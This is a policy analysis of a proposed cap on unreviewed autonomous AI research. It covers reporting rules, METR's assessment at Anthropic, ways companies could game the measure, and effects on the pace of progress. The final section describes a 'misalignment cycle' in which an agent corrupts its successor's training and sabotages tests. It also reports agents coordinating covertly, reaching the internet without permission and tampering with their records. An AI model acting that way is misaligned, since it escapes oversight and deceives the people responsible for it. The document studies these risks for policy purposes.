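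The quarterly report would include the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work in each category and the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined. Companies could supplement these figures, but not replace them, with their own estimates, such as how many hours a researcher would have needed. They would also report whether people can intervene before others build on an agent's work, and whether the volume of work leaves supervisors time to assess each action properly.

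To calculate the autonomous share, a regulator needs to know who reviewed each job, because multiplying two of these figures could give the wrong answer. Suppose 30% of a company's research computing power goes to autonomous work, in ARI's sense, and people examine 40% of the outputs. If the examined outputs used a typical amount of computing power, the unreviewed share is 30% × 0.6, or 18%. If people mostly examined small jobs, which used only a tenth of the computing power devoted to autonomous work, the unreviewed share is 27%. The company would comply with a 20% cap in the first case but break it in the second.

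ARI would punish knowingly false statements and failure to keep records, but never a truthful disclosure alone. Under a cap of less than 25%, a company that truthfully reported a share of 25% would be admitting a violation. Companies filling in the same form would then have a reason to classify doubtful work as reviewed, so the government would have to rely more on its own samples.

Three states have passed laws requiring safety frameworks, according to ARI, but no law or bill in the table is known to require a company to report its autonomous share. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed rules mostly do not require specific information about how research is handed over to agents.

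| Law or proposal | Status | What it provides or would provide |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Published safety frameworks and transparency reports |
| New York's frontier AI law | Enacted | Safety frameworks and reports |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025; companies choose whether to sign | Safety and security reports to the EU's AI Office |
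| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill from July 2026, still a proposal in November | Safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in the Senate on 29 September 2025 | A testing programme in the Department of Energy |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 | Emergency powers for the Secretary of Homeland Security |
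| California's computing power bill | Introduced 7 December 2026 | A limit that the state could enforce only with accounts of computing power |
| ARI's plan | Proposal; not a bill | Quarterly data on autonomous work and human review |

Fist and colleagues also want Congress to require companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated research. For now, most of the published figures on autonomy come from companies that chose to release them.

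### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the most extensive independent assessment so far, according to Pistillo and colleagues, though it was not a compliance audit. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

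Reviewers' access improved during that time. An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto its publication but made no redactions. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the six team members publish about risk. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

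In the November assessment, METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its redaction rights to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was slowing the research. METR could list what it had left out, but much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

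The redactions kept evidence from the public, and Anthropic also kept evidence from METR when it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. It dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic publishes its own measurements of that division, so readers have to take the figures on trust. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

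An auditor checking compliance with a cap would need a legal right to finish any check it starts and to give the regulator a full, unredacted report. The public version could omit trade secrets but should state the autonomous share, the sample size and how the auditor decided what counted as review. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, but an auditor with a legal right of entry would not face that risk.

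The auditor would also need different data. Benchmarks and headcount can help show how fast research is moving, but compliance with a cap depends on whether a person examined each task, so the auditor must be able to choose tasks and test the reviewers. This would take more people. At 40 hours a week, METR's team had about 1,100 hours at Anthropic. The sample of 1,300 tasks at Larkfield would use more than half of that, and Larkfield is much smaller than Anthropic, which had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August.

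Auditors' independence is difficult to ensure when few people have the necessary skills. METR disclosed that, during the assessment, one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. ARI proposes restricting moves between auditors and the companies they examine, and rotating the examiners.

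Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not make standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. A cap would at least produce a claim that an auditor with the right records can test, such as "People examined 80% of our research tasks before we relied on them", although this would not establish whether the research is safe.

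The law should also discourage developers from withholding those records. Under the definition proposed earlier, a task counts as autonomous unless the developer can show that a person examined it. If Larkfield refused to let an auditor check 1,000 tasks that it had reported as reviewed, all 1,000 would count as unreviewed, and its autonomous share would rise from 20% to 33%.

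## How developers could meet the cap without reducing autonomy

Larkfield leaves 4,000 of its 10,000 monthly tasks, or 40%, unreviewed. If its agents also corrected 10,000 spelling mistakes in code comments each month, and an employee looked at each correction, the unreviewed share would fall to 4,000 of 20,000, or 20%. Every record the laboratory showed the auditor would be accurate, and its agents would have as much freedom as before.

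### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which comes from a 1975 observation by the economist Charles Goodhart, says that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone puts pressure on them "for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). At present, a low autonomous share probably means that people examine much of a company's research. If a fine depended on the share, companies would look for the cheapest way to lower it, which might not require anyone to examine the research.

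*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four ways a measure can fail as a target, which Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish in their work. In adversarial failure, someone games the measure on purpose. In causal failure, changing the measure does nothing for the goal, as with the spelling corrections. In extremal failure, the relationship between the measure and the goal breaks down at extremes; for example, people who review 6,000 tasks a month carefully might only click through 9,500. In regressional failure, the measure matches the goal imperfectly from the start, as a task count does when it gives fixing a typo the same weight as a new training method.

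Gaming can also make oversight worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that harm is more likely when very large gaps between the measure and the goal are not especially rare. At Larkfield, gaming could do harm if the employee checking spelling would otherwise have been reading changes to the training code.

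People have already padded another measure of AI use. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and ranked staff by the tokens they consumed. According to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, some employees set agents to unnecessary tasks to climb the rankings. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon and Meta soon scrapped such tracking. A company under a cap would have the opposite aim, but it could also use unnecessary work to make its research look less automated.

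### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan's fuel-economy rules are a well-measured example of the same problem. Each car's target depends on its weight and falls in steps as weight increases. Under the standard for 2010, the target was 13 km per litre for a car just below 1,520 kg and 10.5 km per litre for a car at 1,520 kg. Each manufacturer had to meet the average target for the cars it sold. It could do so by making a car more efficient, or by making it slightly heavier to qualify for a lower target, even though added weight tends to increase fuel use.

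Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for added weight in data on all new cars sold from 2001 to 2013, which covered about 1,100 to 1,700 versions a year. They counted the versions in each 10 kg weight band, fitted a smooth curve to the counts away from the steps, and compared the curve with the counts at the steps. At 1,520 kg there were 3.75 times as many versions as the curve predicted. When Japan moved the steps in 2009, the clusters moved with them, which is hard to explain except as a response to the rule. Manufacturers had added an average of 110 kg to about 10% of cars.

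Kei cars, the smallest cars, make a useful comparison because their target under the new standard hardly changed with weight. Most kei cars that newly qualified for a fuel-economy subsidy had become more efficient and slightly lighter. Their buyers may care more about fuel economy, so the rule may not explain all the difference.

A percentage cap resembles the weight-based target, because the unreviewed work it allows (c × T) grows with a total the company controls. It would probably be easier to game, since an inspector can weigh a car but has to judge what counts as a task. *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018) reports that the weight-based rule was twice as costly as a flat standard with tradable credits. A flat rule for AI research could allow each company a fixed number of unreviewed tasks. Padding the total would then achieve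 nothing, though a company could still merge its unreviewed tasks so that they count as fewer.

### Splitting and merging tasks

If Larkfield records 5,000 of its 6,000 reviewed tasks as three tasks each, its count of reviewed tasks rises to 16,000, and the share is 4,000/20,000, or 20%. It could instead combine its 4,000 unreviewed tasks into 1,500 larger ones, which would make the share 1,500/7,500, also 20%.

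An auditor might notice that the number of tasks has changed sharply while the amount of code and computing time has not. Either trick would also multiply the ratio of the average unreviewed task's size to the average reviewed task's size by about 2.7.

The remedy is to define a task by an event in the logs, such as a merge into shared code or a finished training job, and have auditors recount a sample. Engineers can still choose how often to merge, so the company will always have some control over the number of tasks counted.

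### Adding trivial reviewed work

To bring its share down to c by padding, a company must add

P = A/c − T

reviewed tasks. For Larkfield, that is 4,000/0.2 − 10,000 = 10,000 tasks under a 20% cap and 30,000 under a 10% cap. Agents can produce trivial tasks in any number, so the only real cost is the time people spend glancing at them.

Rapid growth in short, similar tasks that no later work depends on is a sign that a developer is padding the count with reviewed tasks. Auditors could exclude reviewed tasks from the count if removing them would affect no model, experiment or decision. This takes judgement, because many genuine experiments also lead nowhere. Separate caps for broad types of task are a more reliable remedy, because reviewed spelling corrections could then not offset unreviewed changes to the training code.

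### Collecting nominal approvals

Larkfield could comply honestly by reviewing 2,000 more tasks. If people sign off on those tasks without really examining them, the reported share still falls to 20%. This can happen without anyone planning it, because managers may announce the target without giving engineers more time to meet it. Pistillo and colleagues quote an industry disclosure that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

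Approvals that take seconds or arrive in a rush at the end of the month are suspicious. Chan and colleagues propose that companies take random samples of agents' output and record what kind of human review each item had, which defects were found, and when. These records would allow a subtler test. If reviewed work has as many defects as unreviewed work, the review may be achieving little, or people may be reviewing the hardest work.

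Planted faults and comprehension audits can show which approvals are nominal, and the regulator can then correct the share. Suppose auditors re-examine 200 of the 8,000 tasks that Larkfield reports as reviewed and find that 50 of the approvals were nominal. The regulator would apply that rate to all 8,000 and count about 2,000 of them as unreviewed, which would return the share to 40%. Managers would have a reason to discourage nominal approvals, because each one found in the sample would cause 40 tasks to be counted as unreviewed.

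### Relabelling research

Larkfield could also bring its share down to 20% by relabeling 2,500 unreviewed research tasks as product work, or as safety research if the rule exempts it. It could instead label 2,000 unreviewed research tasks as product work and 2,000 reviewed product tasks as research. This swap would lower the share to 20% too, but it would be harder to notice because the total number of research tasks would stay at 10,000.

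Relabelling research as product work can be detected when "product" code or data turns up in a training run. The regulator should therefore classify work by its use, counting anything that goes into training, testing or monitoring a model as research, whichever team did it. Tax records offer another check, since Chan and colleagues note that companies already track research spending for tax purposes under standardised definitions. Where research earns a tax credit, a company has a reason to label work as research, and an inspector could ask why a project claimed as research for tax is reported as product work under the cap. The two definitions may differ, so a mismatch would need explaining but would not prove evasion.

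### Using contractors, affiliates and customers

If Larkfield moves 2,500 of its unreviewed tasks to an affiliate and buys back the results, its own share falls to 20%. Outside firms could also use a company's model to generate data for that company, and AI Futures Project sees the same weakness in its own limits on computing power. Such a firm could also run reinforcement learning trials and send back the graded results. The company's accounts would show only a customer using its model. Training on the records of ordinary customers would also turn commercial use into research.

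Warning signs include a supplier with only one important client and large deliveries of data just before a training run. AI Futures Project proposes an agreement against such purchases and against training on customers' records, and also wants auditors to confirm that external use is really external. A more lenient cap could allow the purchases but count bought work as the buyer's own, and as unreviewed unless a person examined it before the buyer relied on it. For customers' records a ban is simpler, because nobody could sensibly count millions of conversations as tasks.

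The regulator would also have to count affiliates together with their parent company, which would give developers another way to meet the cap. Preparing data is AI research, so Larkfield could buy a data-labelling firm whose staff complete 10,000 small tasks a month. Larkfield's autonomous share would fall to 20%, even if every task were classified correctly. Separate caps for each type of task would limit the benefit of such a purchase.

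### Shifting work between periods

AI Futures Project also warns that companies could generate data before a cap begins and use it afterward. If Larkfield's agents made 6,000 unreviewed datasets in December and the cap began in January, a rule that counted work when agents produced it would miss them all. Counting work when the company first relies on it would catch most of them. Larkfield might still run a token experiment on each dataset in December to make its first use predate the cap, so the rule should also count old, unexamined data when it first enters a full training run.

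Delaying the use of finished work helps a developer meet the cap only temporarily. Larkfield could put aside 2,500 unreviewed tasks in January and report 20%. If it used them in February along with that month's work, it would report 6,500/12,500, or 52%. To keep reporting 20%, it would have to put aside 2,500 more tasks every month and would have 30,000 unused by the end of the year. Delaying makes sense only if the company expects a looser cap or plans to use the saved work all at once. Auditors can look for growing stores of unused work, and averaging the share over three months reduces the gain from delaying tasks for a few weeks.

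Publishing the autonomous share every month might also encourage developers to meet the cap before their compliance is tested. Japan tested carmakers' compliance with its fuel-economy standards only in a target year, yet Ito and Sallee found that carmakers responded earlier, possibly because buyers could see how each car compared with the standard.

### How the tricks change with the denominator

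Splitting a task does not change its total hours or computing power. But a developer could still easily pad its labour hours. For example, 48,000 more hours of trivial supervised agent work would lower Larkfield's autonomous share of hours from 25% to 20%.

Padding is expensive when the cap applies to computing power. Larkfield's agents allocate 76,000 of the 950,000 chip hours in its job logs, or 8%. To meet a 5% cap by padding, the laboratory would have to add 570,000 chip hours of reviewed work, which would cost $1.14 million a month at an assumed $2 per chip hour. Having an employee press "start" on jobs that agents chose would be far cheaper.

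| Denominator | What works poorly | What a company might do instead | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Making agents run faster | Split, merge or pad tasks | Recount a sample by a fixed definition |
| Labour hours | Splitting and merging | Keep supervised agents busy with trivial jobs | Compare hours with useful output |
| Computing power | Splitting, merging and cheap padding | Have people launch jobs that agents designed, or book research as customer use | Ask who chose the job and trace its results |
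| Major decisions | Adding trivial decisions | Divide a large training run into several below the threshold | Add related runs together |

Requiring companies to meet several limits at once would defeat many of these tricks. Adding spelling corrections, for example, would barely change a share measured by computing power or major decisions. Approvals given without real review lower the share under all four denominators, so a regulator needs to test reviewers whichever denominator it chooses.

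### Honest reclassification

Companies sometimes have good reasons to change their records. A team may discover that it has been logging website maintenance as research. Chan and colleagues also point out that companies organise research differently, so the same category can mean different things at two companies. But they warn that companies might understate automation for fear that the government will intervene.

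An inspector can look for selective removal of tasks by checking how the share changes. If Larkfield removes 1,000 wrongly labelled tasks and they are typical of the rest, about 400 of them will be unreviewed, and the share will stay at about 40%. If 900 are unreviewed, the share falls to 3,100/9,000, or 34%. There may be an innocent explanation, such as agents doing most of the website maintenance, but the inspector should ask for it.

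A rule could require companies to announce a new classification before using it, apply it to every task of that kind, and recalculate the past year's figures. A company with an honest reason for reclassifying tasks should accept a change that raises its reported share of autonomous research as readily as one that lowers it. Regulators could then penalize only knowingly false records and require only a corrected share for honest mistakes.

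### What gaming would cost

For Japanese car makers, gaming the rule by adding weight was not much cheaper than complying. In 2009, the government began offering about $1,000 to buyers of cars that met the new standard early. Ito and Sallee used changes to 675 cars between 2008 and 2012 to estimate that adding 100 kg cost manufacturers and buyers together about $1,621, and that saving one litre of fuel per 100 km cost them about $1,494. In their model, the cost rises with the square of the change.

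Under the new standard, the fuel economy target drops from 14.4 to 13.2 km per litre when a car's weight reaches 1,540 kg. On these estimates, a car 55 kg below that step would cost about $490 to make heavy enough for the lower target, and about $595 to make more efficient by 1.2 km per litre. Apart from kei cars, most cars that gained the subsidy became both heavier and more efficient.

At Larkfield, the difference would be far larger. The table assumes that staff cost $150 an hour and that a proper review takes an hour, a glance at a trivial task one minute, and a nominal approval 30 seconds.

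| Way to report 20% | Staff time per month | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Properly review 2,000 more tasks | 2,000 hours | $300,000 |
| Add 10,000 trivial reviewed tasks | 167 hours | $25,000 |
| Give 2,000 nominal approvals | 17 hours | $2,500 |
| Record 5,000 reviewed tasks as three each | Almost none after a software change | Almost nothing |

A company that cared only about money would give nominal approvals unless the expected fine exceeded the $297,500 it saved. If inspectors caught one false month in four, the fine for each one caught would have to be at least $1.2 million.

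Even that fine would be too low if Larkfield had no staff to spare for review, because it would then have to drop 2,500 of its 10,000 tasks to comply honestly. The laboratory spends $4.8 million a month on staff. If the 10,000 tasks are together worth at least that much and the dropped ones are typical, complying would cost it at least $1.2 million a month, and the fine would have to be at least $4.8 million.

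## How a cap would affect the speed of AI progress

If Larkfield obeyed a 20% cap honestly and could not review any faster, it would complete 7,500 tasks a month instead of 10,000. This 25% drop would not necessarily make its models improve 25% more slowly, because the pace also depends on which tasks it drops, how much computing power it has, and how much AI speeds up the work that people still do or review.

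### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law estimates how much a whole job speeds up when part of it does. Suppose a project takes people 100 days. Agents then take over a part p of the original work and do it k times as fast, while people do the rest at their old pace. If the steps follow one another, the project takes (1 − p) + p/k of its original time, so it speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

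If agents work ten times as fast as people and do half of a project that would take people 100 days, the project takes 50 + 5 = 55 days, a speed-up of 1.8. If they do 90% of it, the project takes 10 + 9 = 19 days, a speed-up of 5.3. At that share, people would still need ten days for their part even if the agents were infinitely fast, so the speed-up could never exceed 10.

| Part of the original work automated | Speed-up if agents are 10 times as fast | Speed-up if agents are infinitely fast | Agents' share of elapsed time at 10 times |
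|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 2% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 9% |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 47% |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 | 91% |

On this reasoning, a cap would firmly limit progress. If agents may do at most a share c of the original work, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − c), however good the agents become. A 20% cap would limit the speed-up to a factor of 1.25, which is also the ratio of Larkfield's 7,500 permitted tasks to the 6,000 that its people do or review.

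The ceiling holds only if the regulator counts the original work. In the 19-day project, agents do 90% of what people used to do, but they account for only nine of the 19 days, or 47%. Someone who timed the project would conclude that people still did most of it. Let a be the agents' share of the elapsed time. Each day now covers (1 − a) days of original work by people and a × k days by agents, so

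S = 1 + a(k − 1)

If a cap let agents work autonomously for at most 20% of a project's elapsed time, agents ten times as fast as people could make the project 2.8 times as fast, and agents 100 times as fast could make it almost 21 times as fast. The same cap would therefore allow faster progress as agents got faster.

### Where the law fails

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks done one after another, and research rarely works like that. If people could do their ten days of work while the agents did theirs, the project would take ten days instead of 19. Agents can also replace a human step with a cruder method. A researcher might spend four days deciding which of 20 experiments is worth running, whereas agents could run all 20, using more computing power. And a company may drop a step, such as writing reports that colleagues no longer read.

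The most important assumption for a cap is that people keep working at their old pace. AI also speeds up work that people do or review. If that work goes m times as fast, the formula becomes

S = 1 / ((1 − p)/m + p/k)

Suppose a cap limits agents to doing 20% of AI research autonomously, and they do that part almost instantly. If people do the other 80% at their usual speed, research goes 1.25 times as fast. If AI helps people do that 80% five times as fast, research goes 5/0.8 = 6.25 times as fast, and the company still complies with the cap.

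Speeding up one research activity doesn't speed up research as a whole by the same amount. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that if each line is as good as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone had made a researcher between two and eight times as productive. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

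### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on actual acceleration is METR's November assessment, which compares Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that the score has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate of a doubling applies to well-specified tasks.

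The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later gain, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic's unreleased internal models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could have argued this.

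METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, Lorica reports. Epoch AI found an earlier break in the trend that had no obvious connection to automated research. In April 2026 it reported that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. If METR's baseline includes many models from before that change, part of the doubling may come from the shift to reasoning models.

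Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet sped up research by a factor of two, but its view was less settled. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the statement, Anthropic called it plausible that the factor exceeded two, though it thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low.

If METR is roughly right, progress doubled while Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research, so a 20% cap might have changed nothing there. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic, in its May review of an earlier company risk report, for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before full automation.

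### How much labour it takes to double progress

People inside AI companies often describe their gains from AI in terms of productivity, but a large gain in productivity produces a much smaller gain in AI progress. In April, Anthropic suggested that Claude Mythos Preview had made its staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what such a number could mean and favours a measure called serial labour acceleration. On this measure, a factor of four means that a company would be equally happy with AI assistance or with staff who had no AI but did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

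Making everyone four times as fast is far more useful than hiring four times as many people, since a large team has to coordinate and cannot divide every problem. Such a speed-up is also very different from the fraction of work done by AI. Redwood Research notes that AI doing 90% of the work can be much less useful than making everyone ten times as fast. One reason is Amdahl's law, under which automating 90% of the work gives a tenfold speed-up only if the agents are infinitely fast.

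To convert labour into progress, Redwood Research assumes that better algorithms supply about two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs the other third. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. If L is the serial labour acceleration and C is the growth in computing power for experiments, both relative to a baseline of 1, the pace of overall progress is

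G = (2/3) × L^0.55 × C^0.45 + 1/3

If C is unchanged, making staff four times as fast multiplies algorithmic progress by about 2.15 and overall progress by about 1.75. To double overall progress, staff would have to be about 5.3 times as fast. The exponents are guesses, and Redwood Research considers a labour exponent of 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible. With those exponents, staff would have to be 3.7 or 21 times as fast, respectively, to double overall progress.

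| Source | Labour speed-up needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research, April 2026 | About 5.3 |
| AI Futures Project's model, according to Redwood Research | About 8 |
| Cotra, November 2026 | About 4 to 9 at first, perhaps 10 by now |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Roughly ten times what it then observed, or about 40 if that was 4 |

Cotra reaches a similar range with a shorter calculation. To double overall progress, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. The required speedup then rises because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra guesses that it may be about tenfold after several months at the higher pace. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, but the match is weak support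 because, as METR pointed out in its May review, it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind.

The estimates have changed quickly. In April, Redwood Research's best guess for Anthropic's actual serial labour acceleration was about 1.55. Under Redwood's formula, that would make progress only 1.18 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Either Anthropic's agents became much more useful between spring and autumn, or outsiders had badly underestimated them.

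### Computing power and the cost of a cap

Researchers disagree about how soon a shortage of computing power will stop extra labour from speeding up AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models a world in which better algorithms depend on investment in computing power. In that world, the length of task AI can complete grows in proportion to computing power, and AI cannot set off runaway progress by improving software alone. The model fits the steady trends of 2019 to 2025, but most of the acceleration METR measured came after that period.

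Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the strongest versions of this view are wrong, because extra labour roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic before computing power limited it. Davidson still considers it plausible that computing power will become the limit somewhat later. Some algorithms may also emerge only in larger training runs, so a company whose stock of chips stopped growing might never find them. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

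A cap on unreviewed work slows research less when computing power limits research more. Suppose AI has already doubled the pace of progress at Larkfield, and that completing 25% fewer tasks has the same effect as losing 25% of its research labour. Under Redwood Research's formula, overall progress would then be about 12% slower, so a year's progress would take nearly 14 months. The loss is 7% if the exponent for labour is 0.3, and 15% if it is 0.7.

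Larkfield could lose less than that by dropping its least useful tasks. It could lose more if people had to review each experiment before the next one began. A chain of 30 one-day experiments takes a month without review and two months if each one waits a day for a reviewer. A laboratory that wanted to stay fast would therefore use its unreviewed allowance for long chains of experiments that build on one another, and have people review work that can wait.

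A limit on computing power works differently because it affects experiments directly. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts the share of its chips used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%. If all of those chips are counted as computing power for experiments and research labour stays the same, algorithmic progress slows to about 58% of its former pace under the same formula. But agents also run on those chips. If their labour fell in the same proportion, algorithmic progress would slow to about 30% of its former pace.

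### Modelled slowdowns

AI Futures Project has modelled its proposed limits in more detail, assuming that the minimum shares for customers and safety research begin when AI has fully automated software engineering, and that the equivalent of 10% of computing power then goes to capabilities research. It compares progress under these limits with full-speed progress, using the median assumptions of two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Most of the time the limits add comes at relatively low levels of capability. Starting the limits earlier delays automated software engineering itself, but adds less time to the period after it.

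The alternative rule would keep models out of research until nine months after training. Compared with the minimum shares, it would allow faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high levels. A nine-month-old model is only slightly worse than the latest one when progress is slow but far worse when progress is fast, so the rule would slow progress more as the danger grows.

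The project's figures for particular rules, such as a delay of about a year from a 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, deserve wide margins of error. In August, even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings imply a speedup of at least that size by then, and they have not settled what their model got wrong.

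They now expect that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If so, a cap that took two years to become law would come too late to affect most of the acceleration.

### Whether the extra time comes too early

AI Futures Project objects that a constant percentage of computing power, including its own minimum shares, delays AI progress mostly early on, when extra time is least valuable. This is one reason the project prefers limits based on assessed risk.

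Suppose AI development passes through three stages that would take 12, six and two months at full speed. A cap that halves the pace throughout would double the length of each stage, adding 20 months in total. Of that extra time, 60% would come in the first stage and only 10% in the last.

A cap on autonomous research might do the opposite. It has little effect while people still review most work, and its effect grows with the share of research that agents would otherwise do alone. The table uses invented stages and shares. It assumes that people can do or review the same number of tasks in every stage, that research labour is proportional to the number of tasks completed, and that algorithmic progress depends on labour as Redwood Research estimates.

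| Stage | Length at full speed | Unreviewed share without a cap | Delay from halving the pace | Delay from a 20% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 12 months | 30% | 12 months | 0.9 months |
| Middle | 6 months | 80% | 6 months | 6.9 months |
| Late | 2 months | 95% | 2 months | 7.2 months |

Here nearly half the extra time comes in the last stage, but this depends almost entirely on review staying slow. If better tools let people review ten times as many tasks by the late stage, the delay in that stage would shrink from 7.2 months to 0.6. It would also shrink if people approved tasks without really reviewing them, even if the tools did not improve. The timing objection therefore applies to a cap on autonomy only if review speeds up along with research. If review stays slow, much of the delay comes late, when companies are most tempted to drop the cap.

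### Why experts disagree about acceleration

How much a cap could slow AI progress depends on how automated research would develop without one. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a closed workshop on how such research might develop, with people from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues reported in January 2026 that participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much sooner.

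The workshop report describes four models behind these expectations. The last column of the table applies a 20% cap to each.

| Model | What happens without a cap | Likely effect of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each gain in automation speeds up the next, and human involvement falls towards zero | Large, unless review speeds up as well |
| Fizzle | Automation keeps growing, but each improvement takes more effort and capabilities level off | Slows research that would have slowed anyway |
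| Amdahl's law | Some activities resist automation and set the overall pace | Small if those activities already keep the unreviewed share low |
| Expanding pie | People keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do | Small at first, even if progress is fast |

The workshop reached no consensus, and Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will produce one soon, because each side can explain away evidence against it. At the time of the workshop, models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the models to the computer and predict a sudden improvement once developers fixed it. Rapid automation is just as ambiguous, since it may mean that agents will soon do the remaining tasks, or that companies have automated the easy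 ones and progress is about to stall.

METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with a plateau that has already begun. But it does not settle the argument, because it covers well-specified tasks, which sceptics at the workshop expected AI to master first. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether people keep having to take on new kinds of work that agents cannot do. If so, the autonomous share should level off well below 100%, even at companies with no cap.

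## How a cap would affect the risk of losing control

Supporters of a cap also expect it to reduce the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Its effect depends on which work people go back to reviewing. Reviewing more spelling corrections while leaving agents to train the next model would lower the autonomous share without reducing the risk.

### How a model could pass on its faults

Pistillo and colleagues describe a path to losing control called a "misalignment cycle". A company unknowingly hands part of its research to a misaligned agent. The agent influences how the company trains its next model, perhaps by altering the training data or the reward model, which scores a model's answers during training. The agent may also sabotage the tests that would reveal the misalignment. The company then puts the new model to work on research, where it does the same to its successor, and each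 model is more capable than the last. This cycle does not require an intelligence explosion, and Pistillo and colleagues think the risks could begin to materialise today.

Incidents in 2026 support the first link, that companies use agents that can seriously misbehave. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and reached the internet without permission. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. An agent trying to corrupt its successor would need to hide its actions in the same way.

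The second link is agents' access to training, which companies have confirmed in their disclosures. Agents write research code, generate and filter training data, and sometimes supply the rewards.

There is also evidence that tests can miss a misaligned model. Pistillo and colleagues cite "Hacker-Opus", which researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned and which standard evaluations did not distinguish from production models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that appeared during internal use of a model built for long tasks and that none of the company's existing tests had caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before letting some staff use the model again.

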